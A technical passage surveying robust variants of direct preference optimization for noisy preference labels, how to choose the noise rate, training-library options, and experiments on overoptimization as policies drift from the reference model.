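*InstanT* (2023), a paper on classification with few labels, proves that three informative noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the noise. With two classes, a label is informative unless it is effectively a coin toss. Three labels are probably needed because there are three unknowns, the share of examples in the first class and an error rate for each class, while two interchangeable labels per example give only two independent frequencies. For preferences, the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so a single flip rate is enough and two labels can suffice.

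However, the theorem assumes that every example has one true class. That may hold when the answers are solutions to a mathematics problem, but not when people have different tastes. In that case, more votes from different people give a more precise estimate of q but don't separate p from e. If 82% of a thousand votes favor one answer, the result fits a true preference of 90% with 10% of the labels flipped just as well as a true preference of 82% with no flips.

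Asking the same people twice can separate labeling errors from real differences in preference. If each person has a fixed preference and labels flip independently with probability e, a person's two labels disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). At e = 0.1 this is 18%, while labels from two different people disagree 30% of the time if a share p = 0.9 of people prefer the same response. The rate at which people contradict themselves gives e, and the recorded share of labels favoring that response then gives p. In practice, people may remember their first answer, which makes the estimate of e too low, or change their minds, which makes it too high.

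Repeated votes also provide the soft scores that DPO-PRO and graded cDPO need, although a few votes give only a rough score. For example, eight votes out of ten give an estimated share of 80%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. Asking one AI judge ten times is cheaper, but it measures how consistent the judge is, not how much people disagree.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose again that 90% of people prefer y⁺ and 10% of labels flip, so the recorded share favoring y⁺ is 0.82. With very many labels and the noise rate set to ε, rDPO fits a preference probability of (0.82 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and cDPO fits 0.82(1 − 2ε) + ε. The correct margin is 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9.

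| Assumed ε | rDPO, fitted preference | rDPO, margin | cDPO, fitted preference | cDPO, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.856 | 1.78 | 0.788 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| 0.15 | 0.957 | 3.11 | 0.724 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.03 | No finite value | 0.692 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | No finite value | 0.564 | 0.26 |

At ε = 0.2, rDPO would need a preference probability of 1.03. No margin can produce that, so the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Setting ε too low is much safer, since the worst outcome is ordinary DPO. With cDPO, setting ε too high only makes the model more conservative.

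rDPO has a finite target only if ε exceeds the true rate e by less than (1 − 2e)(1 − p). With 10% flips, this leaves room for an error of 0.08 on a pair with p = 0.9 but only 0.008 on a pair with p = 0.99. The likely mistake is also in the dangerous direction, because published noise rates include honest disagreement. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair and no labels flip, a developer who enters the 20% minority share as ε turns each of these preferences into a certainty.

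The shape of the loss can limit the harm from setting ε too high. With ε = 0.2, neither the exact likelihood nor rDPO has a finite target margin in this example. The exact likelihood's push toward a larger margin fades as the margin grows, while rDPO's average push never drops below 0.033. The squared loss with the rDPO correction has a finite target, but it is too large, at 0.53 instead of 0.40.

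A single ε is also wrong for most pairs if the flip rate varies between them. In their tests, Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a rule based on features of the answers. The table shows Pythia 1B's accuracy on unflipped test pairs, in percent.

| Dataset and method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
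| UltraFeedback, cDPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, cDPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 60.9 |
| HH_Golden, rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |

rDPO led DPO by three to four points at 10% and 20% flips on both datasets, and fell behind at 40%. cDPO stayed within about two points of DPO throughout.

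Choosing the strength of a worst-case loss carries a similar risk. In the UltraFeedback experiment of *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 had an average reward 11% below DPO's without added label noise and 25% above it at a noise level of 0.6. With ρ = 0.008, its average reward was 5% and 12% above DPO's at those noise levels, respectively.

### Choosing ε with noisy validation labels

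Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the noise rate ε is known, but in practice they tuned it by accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset. For the helpful-harmless dialogues they chose 0.1, the lowest of the four values they tried, so a smaller one might have done better.

Random errors in validation labels shrink the accuracy gap between two models, but the better model still scores higher on average. If a model orders a share A of the pairs correctly and the labels flip at random at rate e, its measured accuracy is e + (1 − 2e)A on average. With 20% flips, a gap of two points shrinks to 1.2. With 2,000 test pairs, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point.

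The larger problem is that accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks higher, while ε is meant to correct the size of the margin. With plentiful labels, rDPO ranks the answers the same way for every ε below one half. Differences in accuracy between values of ε therefore come from limited data and limited training, and the value with the highest accuracy may not be close to the true flip rate.

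Validation loss doesn't solve the problem of choosing ε. The ordinary DPO loss on noisy labels is lowest for a model that predicts the recorded 82%, so choosing ε by this loss leads to ε = 0. Comparing the rDPO loss across values of ε leads to the largest one, because a higher ε lowers the average loss of any model that mostly agrees with the labels.

A developer can instead compare the answers that the trained models generate, using a judge that was not used for labelling, and this may lead to a different choice. On UltraFeedback with 10% of labels flipped, Xu and colleagues found that rDPO was four points more accurate than DPO but had a win rate 3.5 points lower.

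Another option is to estimate the flip rate by rechecking a random sample of labels. If 10% are wrong, checking 400 labels gives the rate to within three percentage points at two standard errors. That is precise enough for pairs on which 90% of people agree, but pairs with 99% agreement would require checking about 5,600 labels, because rDPO tolerates an error of only 0.008 in the flip rate there. A label must be counted as wrong only if it was a mistake, not if the annotator honestly preferred the less popular answer.

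Changing ε at a fixed β also changes how far the policy moves from the reference policy. For cDPO, the target distance, z*/β, is about 22 both for ε = 0.1 with β = 0.1 and for ε = 0.25 with β = 0.05. If answers improve when a developer raises ε, raising β instead might therefore have had the same effect.

### Options in training libraries

In TRL, the Hugging Face training library, the `loss_type` argument selects the loss. The current DPO trainer manual describes the relevant options as follows.

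| loss_type | Loss | Role of beta (default 0.1) | Role of label_smoothing (default 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid (default) | DPO | Penalty on departure from the reference | None described |
| robust | rDPO | The same | Flip rate, from 0 to just below 0.5 |
| hinge | Hinge | Reciprocal of the margin | None described |
| ipo | Squared | The coefficient τ in the IPO paper | None described |

Selecting "robust" without setting label_smoothing has no effect, because rDPO with ε = 0 is DPO. The manual gives 0.1 as a typical value recommended by the rDPO paper, a value Chowdhury and colleagues tuned on one dataset.

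An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that setting label_smoothing with the default loss gives cDPO. The current version mentions the argument only for rDPO and for EXO, a different method with a recommended value of 0.001, so anyone who wants cDPO should check the code of the installed version. The difference matters because the same value of 0.1 penalizes large margins in cDPO but rewards them in rDPO.

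The effect of the default β also depends on the loss. According to the older documentation, TRL's squared loss averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer, whereas DPO sums them. With β = 0.1, the target is therefore a difference of 5 per token instead of 5 for the whole answer. A β taken from a paper that sums log-probabilities would be far too small for TRL's version.

PyTorch's torchtune also offers label smoothing, along with a separate hinge loss. The library for Google's Gemma models and the training service Baseten each have a label_smoothing option that is off by default. Baseten's documentation calls the smoothed loss conservative DPO. TRL's list of losses doesn't include Dr. DPO, ROPO, or any of the worst-case methods.

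Reports of actual use are harder to find than the options. In the forum thread *Question about cDPO*, athirdpath asked the developer of a community model about its use of cDPO, and the developer pointed to TRL's label_smoothing argument. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists TRL settings for published methods, lists a different modification of DPO for Tülu 3, a well-known open training recipe. Its loss divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length to counter length bias rather than wrong labels.

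## What experiments show about overoptimization

Developers usually choose β, ε or β′ by comparing a few finished models. This can show which model is better, but not whether a loss prevents overoptimization. Testing that requires plotting, for each loss, how true quality changes as the model moves away from its reference policy. Researchers have plotted these curves for DPO, the hinge loss and the squared loss, and found that quality rises and then falls. They do not appear to have published such curves for most losses designed to handle wrong labels.

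### What a proper test requires

If a robust loss beats DPO at β = 0.1, it may produce better answers at every distance from the reference policy. Alternatively, both losses may follow the same curve of answer quality against distance, with DPO further along it and already past the peak. In that case, DPO with a higher β or fewer training steps would have done just as well.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to train models with each loss at many strengths, measure each model's KL divergence and true quality, and compare models at equal KL. If a gold model supplies the labels, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, the experimenter can also flip a known share of them and repeat all the runs to separate the effect of flipped labels on quality from that of divergence from the reference model.

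Comparing models after the same number of training steps is not enough, because label flips also change how fast a model moves. At z = 0, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If random flips reverse a share e of the labels, the gradients from flipped and correct labels partly cancel, and the average weight in the correct direction falls to 0.5(1 − 2e). This average is (0.5 − ε)(1 − 2e) for cDPO and stays at 0.5 for rDPO with ε = e.

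| Flip rate e, with ε = e | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With plain gradient descent and a 40% label-flip rate, rDPO would start out five times as fast as DPO and 25 times as fast as cDPO. Optimizers such as Adam reduce this difference because they rescale gradients by their recent size.

Before introducing Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues saw the slowdown in DPO when they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels in the film-review task. Over one pass through the data, the KL divergence grew more slowly than with clean labels, and the true reward was lower. With 40% of the labels flipped, lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, did not bring the reward back to the level of clean training. On this task, then, flips both slowed the model down and reduced the quality it could reach,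 so a loss that handles flips can be useful even if it does not reduce overoptimization.

### The rise and fall in three losses

Tang and colleagues published curves of this kind for six losses in February 2024. A few months later, Rafailov and colleagues examined overoptimization in three of them: DPO, the squared loss (IPO) and the hinge loss, which they call SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β for each combination of loss and model size, which gave 63 finished models, and also evaluated checkpoints saved during training. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

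With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Smaller experiments with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues showed similar trends for DPO and the hinge loss.

At low values of β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. With batches of 128 comparisons, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. The models had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same pairs, which is how a model memorizes individual labels, cannot explain the decline. Wrong labels could still have contributed, because each one affects parameters that all answers share.

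The hinge loss performed much like DPO, although its gradient becomes zero once the margin reaches 1. At a low β, this happens too late to restrain the policy. With β = 0.01, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ before the margin reaches 1.

IPO did better than the other two losses. At the same β it generally stayed closer to the reference policy, and the largest model showed little or no decline in quality. But Rafailov and colleagues used the version of IPO with a target of 1, which near the reference policy restrains a model about as much as DPO with twice the β. The IPO models may therefore not have moved far enough for quality to fall. Tang and colleagues compared losses by KL divergence and found that quality peaked at similar levels and similar distances. IPO may therefore mostly make a given β safer, with little improvement in the best model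 that tuning can find.

At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues trained each configuration only once. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points from the choice of prompts alone, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference between the losses. The rise and subsequent fall in win rate is better supported, because it recurs across losses and model sizes.

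### The fitted curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning against a reward model:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL.

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in DPO. R is the true reward, which Rafailov and colleagues replaced with the GPT-4 win rate.

Setting the derivative α − β − β log d to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd*. At twice that distance, R has fallen to 2(1 − log 2), or 61%, of its peak value, and at 2.7 times that distance it is zero. The KL divergence at these two points is 4 and 7.4 times its value at the peak. Changing α and β changes the height and position of the curve's hump but not its proportions.

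The formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. However, a quadratic function of √KL fitted about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls with √KL, but do not favor this formula over the quadratic. As written, the formula also gives the reference policy a win rate of zero, although that policy wins some comparisons before preference training begins. The formula is convenient for summarizing the curves but does not explain why they turn down.

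### Why accuracy does not reveal the decline

Accuracy on test pairs is easy to compute, and many papers on robust losses report it. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and the hinge loss. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

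A simple construction shows why accuracy can miss overoptimization completely. Take a trained policy π₁ and define a family of policies

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1−k) · π₁(y|x)^k.

The policy π_k is the reference policy at k = 0 and the trained policy at k = 1, and larger values of k continue in the same direction. The normalizing constant cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so the margin of every pair under π_k is k times its margin under π₁. No margin changes sign for positive k, so the accuracy stays the same. The KL divergence grows steadily with k, and the quality of the generated answers can rise and fall. If the model orders all the training pairs correctly, the DPO training loss keeps falling as k increases.

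In Wu and colleagues' results, higher accuracy did not always come with a higher win rate. Across their flip rates, IPO's accuracy on the helpful-harmless dialogues was on average 3.78% higher than DPO's in relative terms. Yet without added flips, IPO's answers won 50.8% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen answers, against 54.4% for DPO's. rDPO also had higher accuracy and a lower win rate than DPO on the original labels. Accuracy is still useful for checking whether flipped labels have damaged the ranking a model learned, but it cannot rule out overoptimization.

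A drop in the probability of the chosen answers isn't a reliable warning sign either. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble samples from it. The average of log(π/π₀) over them is then approximately −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this drop, win rates again rose and then fell as the drop grew.

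Win rates also have problems, because they depend on how the experimenter samples the answers. A lower sampling temperature makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. Wu and colleagues measured win rates on Reddit summaries at several temperatures.

| Temperature | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 | 46.7% | 71.3% |
| 0.75 | 39.5% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 21.3% | 27.8% |

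Dr. DPO's lead shrinks from 25 points at a temperature of 0.5 to 6 points at a temperature of 1. KL divergence normally describes the model's own distribution, which corresponds to a temperature of 1, so a plot that combines it with win rates from a lower temperature mixes two different distributions.

### Overoptimization when the judge supplies the labels

In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, people labelled the summaries and GPT-4 evaluated the results. Some of the decline could therefore come from human errors or from differences between human preferences and GPT-4's judgments. Experiments with a gold model largely avoid both problems, because the same model labels the training data and scores the answers.

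Tang and colleagues compared six losses, using the same preference model (the gold model) to relabel the training summaries and to judge the results. They trained small policies for 20,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 2,000, and compared them with a policy trained directly against the gold model. Win rates for all six losses still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated this kind of test with newer models and three random seeds. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries for two passes, with labels from a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers or a penalty on length did not prevent the decline. χPO, which adds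 a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, avoided it.

These results show a limit to what corrections for random flips can achieve. If no labels are flipped, the correct noise rate is ε = 0, which makes cDPO, rDPO and the exact likelihood identical to DPO, so they follow the same curve and decline at the same point. A positive ε would change the curve, but it would assume label errors that are not there.

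Nguyen and colleagues' own method, IS-DPO, leaves the labels alone. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] · [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)],

with a cap that keeps a few pairs from dominating. The weight is an importance ratio, which makes recorded answers stand in for answers the current policy would produce. If training makes both answers e² times less likely, the pair's weight drops to e⁻⁴, or 0.018. Pairs therefore lose influence as the policy moves away from them, whether their labels are right or wrong, and training slows to a halt.

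At β = 0.01, IS-DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy levelled off at about 30 (√KL of about 5.5), and its win rate did not decline. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference policy than the other methods but still had a higher win rate, so staying close does not fully explain its advantage.

They also trained models on the helpful-harmless dialogues at β = 0.05 and compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers. A reward model and a general-purpose language model judged the comparisons, and the table gives the win rates averaged over three seeds.

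| Method | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The length penalty ranks second under one judge and last under the other. When a robust loss scores best under a single reward model, some of its lead may likewise come from the choice of judge.

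### Why a restrained margin does not fix the distance

IPO pulls margins back towards a target, but it can still overoptimize. To find out why, Tang and colleagues tracked the KL divergence during training, along with the average squared log-ratio difference on recorded pairs. DPO-style losses restrain the second quantity and are supposed to restrain the first as a result. At high β the two rose together. At low β, where overoptimization is most likely, the connection weakened and the choice of loss had the least effect on KL divergence, whose median hardly differed between the six losses.

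Nguyen and colleagues show the same breakdown in an example with four possible answers. They compared the direction in which the squared penalty changes the policy with the direction that would change the KL divergence. At high β the two directions are nearly the same. They diverge as β falls, and at very low β they can oppose each other, so reducing the penalty on recorded answers can increase the KL divergence. Weighting the answers by their importance ratios kept the directions similar throughout.

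*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares performance and KL divergence on the helpful-harmless dialogues at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. It tests DPO, a variant that adjusts the strength of the KL penalty, and two variants that update the reference policy during training. None of these methods corrects for wrong labels.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, trained OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 comparisons and evaluated it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Their method gives less weight to tokens in the rejected answer when penalizing them would work against the chosen answer. As β fell, DPO deteriorated sharply while their method kept improving. Their formula keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens the penalty on all rejected tokens. Some of its stability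 may come from that general weakening rather than from the choice of tokens.

### What papers on robust losses measured

Among the label-robust losses, Dr. DPO has come closest to being properly tested for overoptimization. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and Dr. DPO, both at β = 0.1, on dialogues with 40% of the labels flipped, then measured the model's KL divergence.

| Loss | KL divergence | Win rate |
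|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.32 | 49.00% |
| Dr. DPO | 7.96 | 61.65% |

At nearly the same KL divergence and with this much noise, Dr. DPO produced better answers than DPO. But one point on each curve does not show where either curve peaks. DPO's answers may already have been getting worse at a divergence of 8, or the answers from both methods may still have been improving. The results also don't show how Dr. DPO would perform at 20 or 30.

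Wu and colleagues also varied β on the film-review task and reported that Dr. DPO earned higher and steadier true rewards than DPO, both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped. The experiment covers several training strengths, but it is a weak test for overoptimization because the task can reward empty praise.

The idea that rDPO reduces overoptimization is a conjecture from *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), which studies data whose labels were randomized to protect annotators' privacy. In one experiment where privacy wasn't needed, the researchers flipped about 27% of the labels, and rDPO on the flipped labels beat ordinary DPO. They suggest that the added noise works somewhat like label smoothing and may reduce overoptimization. However, the rDPO loss averaged over random flips equals the DPO loss on the original labels, so any real gain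 has to come from the extra randomness in training. Only a comparison at equal KL could show whether that randomness delays the decline in quality or just slows the model's movement away from the reference model.

Soft labels are more closely connected to overoptimization in work on reward models. In 2024, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed iterative data smoothing for the reward-model stage of RLHF. After each pass through the data, the method moves every label partway toward the model's prediction, replacing y with (1 − γ)y + γσ(z), where z is now the difference between the two rewards.

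For a single pair, this creates a stopping point. Suppose that training can move the margin freely, raising it at a rate η(y − σ(z)) while the label falls at a rate γ(y − σ(z)). A label that starts at y = 1 then satisfies y = 1 − (γ/η)z, and both stop changing when

σ(z) = 1 − (γ/η)z.

When γ/η is 0.1, the margin stops at 1.63. Ten agreeing labels push the margin ten times as hard, which lowers the ratio to 0.01 and raises the stopping point to 3.36. Iterative smoothing therefore reflects the amount of evidence better than cDPO, which would set the same target for one label as for ten. A single reversed label still moves the margin to 1.63 in the wrong direction if nothing else opposes it. The method trains a reward model, so its results don't include a curve for any DPO loss, although a developer could apply the same rule to DPO's labels.

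The table summarizes the tests found so far. "Curve" means a plot of true quality, or a judge's estimate of it, against KL divergence over many training strengths.

| Loss | Curve | Tested with different amounts of label noise |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes, in several studies | Film reviews only |
| Hinge, squared (IPO) | Yes, in two studies | None found |
| Dr. DPO | One KL comparison on dialogues, several β on film reviews | 0% and 40% flips |
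| cDPO, rDPO | None found | None found |
| KLDPO, WDPO, total variation, DPO-PRO, TPO | None found | None found |
| ROPO, FA-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO | None found | None found |

(The last column refers to tests of overoptimization. Most of these losses have results under label noise at a single training strength.)

An experiment of ordinary size could fill the main gaps. Training DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at seven values of β and three flip rates would take 84 runs for one model size, compared with the 63 runs of Rafailov and colleagues. Using three random seeds per setting would raise the total to 252.

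## What label corrections leave untouched: unseen responses and shared biases

Correcting the labels leaves two problems. First, nearly all the losses described so far depend on the policy only through the margins of recorded pairs, so they do not control answers outside the data, where policies with identical margins can behave very differently. Second, the corrections treat a bias that most annotators share as a true preference.

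### Why comparisons fix only differences

Rafailov and colleagues make the first point with linear algebra in their study of overoptimization. List every possible combination of prompt and answer, and let the vector w hold log(π/π₀) for each one. For comparison i, let qᵢ be the vector with +1 at the chosen answer, −1 at the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. The margin is then

zᵢ = β qᵢ · w.

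The matrix Q has the vectors qᵢ as its rows, and the loss depends on the policy only through Qw. If a vector u is in the null space of Q, meaning Qu = 0, adding it to w changes no margin, so the loss stays the same.

The null space is enormous because the matrix has far more columns than rows. It has 92,000 rows, one for each comparison in their summarization data, and about 10⁴⁷⁰ columns for each prompt, one for each possible 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000.

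The probabilities for each prompt must still add up to 1, which rules out many choices of u. But we can always lower the log-probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same amount, which preserves their difference, and give the freed probability to an answer that appears in no comparison. The column for that answer contains only zeros, so the loss stays the same.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. The DPO loss is lowest whenever y₁ and y₂ are equally likely, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between them fits no better than one that almost always produces y₃. Shifting both log-probabilities equally leaves the loss unchanged for any pair, although they suggest that this freedom depends on contradictory labels. The contradiction matters because it gives the DPO loss a finite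 minimum. Smoothing in cDPO does the same for every pair, so the argument applies even if no two labels conflict.

### A finite margin with a free third answer

Suppose there are three answers A, B and C, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. In the only comparison, A is preferred to B. Because the reference policy is uniform, the margin is log(π(A)/π(B)). With ε = 0.1, the cDPO loss is lowest when the margin is log 9, which makes A nine times as likely as B.

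| Policy (A, B, C) | Margin | cDPO loss | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.77 |
| (0.52, 0.06, 0.42) | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.23 |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0.9) | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.74 |

All three policies are optimal, as is every policy of the form (0.9(1 − c), 0.1(1 − c), c) with c below 1. If C is nonsense, the first policy is good and the last is useless. The optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence is the middle one, which gives C more probability than the reference does, so choosing that policy would not remove C either.

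Each policy corresponds to an assumed reward for C. The last policy exactly solves the KL-penalized problem if C's reward exceeds A's by log 10, or about 2.3, and no comparison contradicts that assumption.

Another loss would change only the required ratio between A and B. The squared loss with a target of one half sets the ratio at 1.65, and rDPO keeps raising it. More labels on the same pair would help estimate the ratio but would not limit the probability of C. A comparison between A and C would limit it, and if that comparison favoured A, cDPO would have a single optimum, (0.82, 0.09, 0.09).

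### One preference on a small tree

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether training moves probability to unseen answers. They built a tree in which a model picks one of three actions at each step, much as a language model picks tokens. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three paths through the tree. They then trained it on a single comparison between two of those paths, using DPO, IPO or the hinge loss (SLiC), with β at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

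All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, often to just a few of them. The probability of the recorded paths could fall sharply, and the trend was similar at every β. But the results varied between runs. In one DPO run at β = 0.1, the preferred path kept much of its probability, and three repetitions gave noisy, differing curves. Such variation is to be expected if the loss does not determine the outcome.

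The network was tiny and was trained on only one comparison, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in a language model. Flipped labels did not cause the shift, because the comparison was correct by construction. The shift also occurred with IPO and the hinge loss, even though their targets are finite.

Rafailov and colleagues also propose a token-level explanation, which they did not test separately. They interpret the value of a partly written answer as β log Σ e^(Q/β), where Q is the estimated value of continuing with a particular next token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When β is small, this value is close to the largest Q, so if the model overestimates Q for a token that never follows that text in the data, the error can dominate the value.

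### Do smaller margins limit the drift?

Training will not necessarily reach the bad policies that a loss permits at its optimum. Training starts at the reference policy, and a loss with a finite target margin stops changing the policy once the margin reaches that target. Smaller changes on recorded answers should then mean smaller changes on unseen ones.

The three-answer example supports this argument if each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit. The gradient then raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, without changing C's. Starting from the uniform reference, cDPO stops at probabilities of about 0.69 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.23 for C, so C's probability falls from 1/3 even though its score stays the same. IPO's lower KL divergence at a given β is also consistent with the argument.

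In a language model, the same parameters affect every answer, so answers don't have separate scores. Suppose instead that the policy has only one adjustable weight, on length, and that B, A and C have 100, 200 and 400 words. To make A nine times as likely as B, training must make an answer nine times as likely for every additional 100 words. C then becomes 81 times as likely as A and receives 98.6% of the probability, even though the margin between A and B stops exactly at its target.

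A smaller target reduces the drift. With ε = 0.4, C receives 57%. But keeping ε at 0.1 and raising β from 1 to 5.4 produces the same policy, so the extra smoothing only makes the policy change less. The policy still moves towards longer answers, and it also learns less from the label.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that β in DPO controls only the scale of each example's gradient, whereas an added supervised term can change its direction. Smaller margins are therefore a useful safeguard when a developer cannot tune β or training length carefully, but they do not determine which unseen answers gain probability.

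### Biases that annotators share

Random label flips do not systematically favour either answer, so they partly cancel over enough comparisons, but a shared preference for longer answers does not, because it pushes many labels in the same direction.

Suppose two answers are equally good but 70% of annotators choose the longer one. The correct margin for quality is zero. With many labels and ε = 0.1, the losses fit the following preferences.

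| Loss | Fitted preference for the longer answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 66% | 0.66 |
| DPO | 70% | 0.85 |
| rDPO | 75% | 1.10 |

rDPO strengthens the bias because it assumes that random flips have weakened a larger majority. cDPO weakens it slightly, as it weakens every preference. Dr. DPO at its default setting has no finite target here, since the longer answer has the majority. Methods that discount contradicted labels can make matters worse, because the labels that correctly favour a short answer then lose influence.

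Length is a well-documented example of such a bias. Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which DPO models wrote longer and longer answers during training, while their true win rate eventually stopped improving. Park and colleagues proposed a length penalty, which Rafailov and colleagues tested on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The penalty changed the relationship between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that it may have made the problem worse. The penalized model had higher length-corrected win rates, but it did worse than the ordinary model over part of the KL range. Removing one shared bias evidently left other ways for the policy to go wrong.

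They also measured how much answer length explained the implicit reward, by fitting a straight line relating log(π/π₀) to the number of tokens in each model's answers to new prompts. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features.

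This complicates the case for small margins, since a tightly restrained model may learn the preference for longer answers before it learns subtler signs of quality. However, the measure gives only the share of the variation that length explains, and that share can be high for a policy that training has barely changed, even if its answers are only slightly longer.

### What a guarantee has to assume about coverage

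Theoretical guarantees against overoptimization start from the answers in the data. Suppose that the reference policy generated them. The coverage coefficient of another policy π is

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where the average is over answers that π produces. For the reference policy itself, the coefficient is 1. For a policy that always gives an answer to which the reference assigns a probability of 1%, it is 100, which is also roughly how many samples it takes to see that answer once.

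A method achieves single-policy concentrability if the amount of data it needs to match a target policy depends only on how well the data cover that target. If the data cover some good policy well, the method finds one that is nearly as good, even when the data cover other policies poorly. Without this property, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Theorists call that condition all-policy concentrability, and the known guarantees for DPO depend on it.

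Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe single-policy concentrability as the gold standard in learning from fixed data. For language models, guarantees based on it are informative mainly when the target policy is fairly close to the reference policy, because the concentrability coefficient is always at least e raised to the target's KL divergence from the reference. A divergence of 8 implies a coefficient of at least about 3,000, and a divergence of 30 implies one of at least 10¹³.

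The guarantee also defines quality as the reward that generated the labels, so if annotators favor length, a method can satisfy the guarantee by producing long answers.

### Chi-squared regularization

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, adds a second penalty to the KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence grows with the average ratio π/π₀, whereas the KL divergence grows with the average of its logarithm, so it penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily. In the loss, the change takes one line. Where DPO uses the log of the ratio u = π/π₀, χPO uses

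φ(u) = u + log u.

When an answer becomes ten times as likely, the log term rises by 2.3 and φ rises by 11.3, so at a given β, a modest rise in probability is enough to produce the required margin. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best χPO policy multiplies an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and 22,000.

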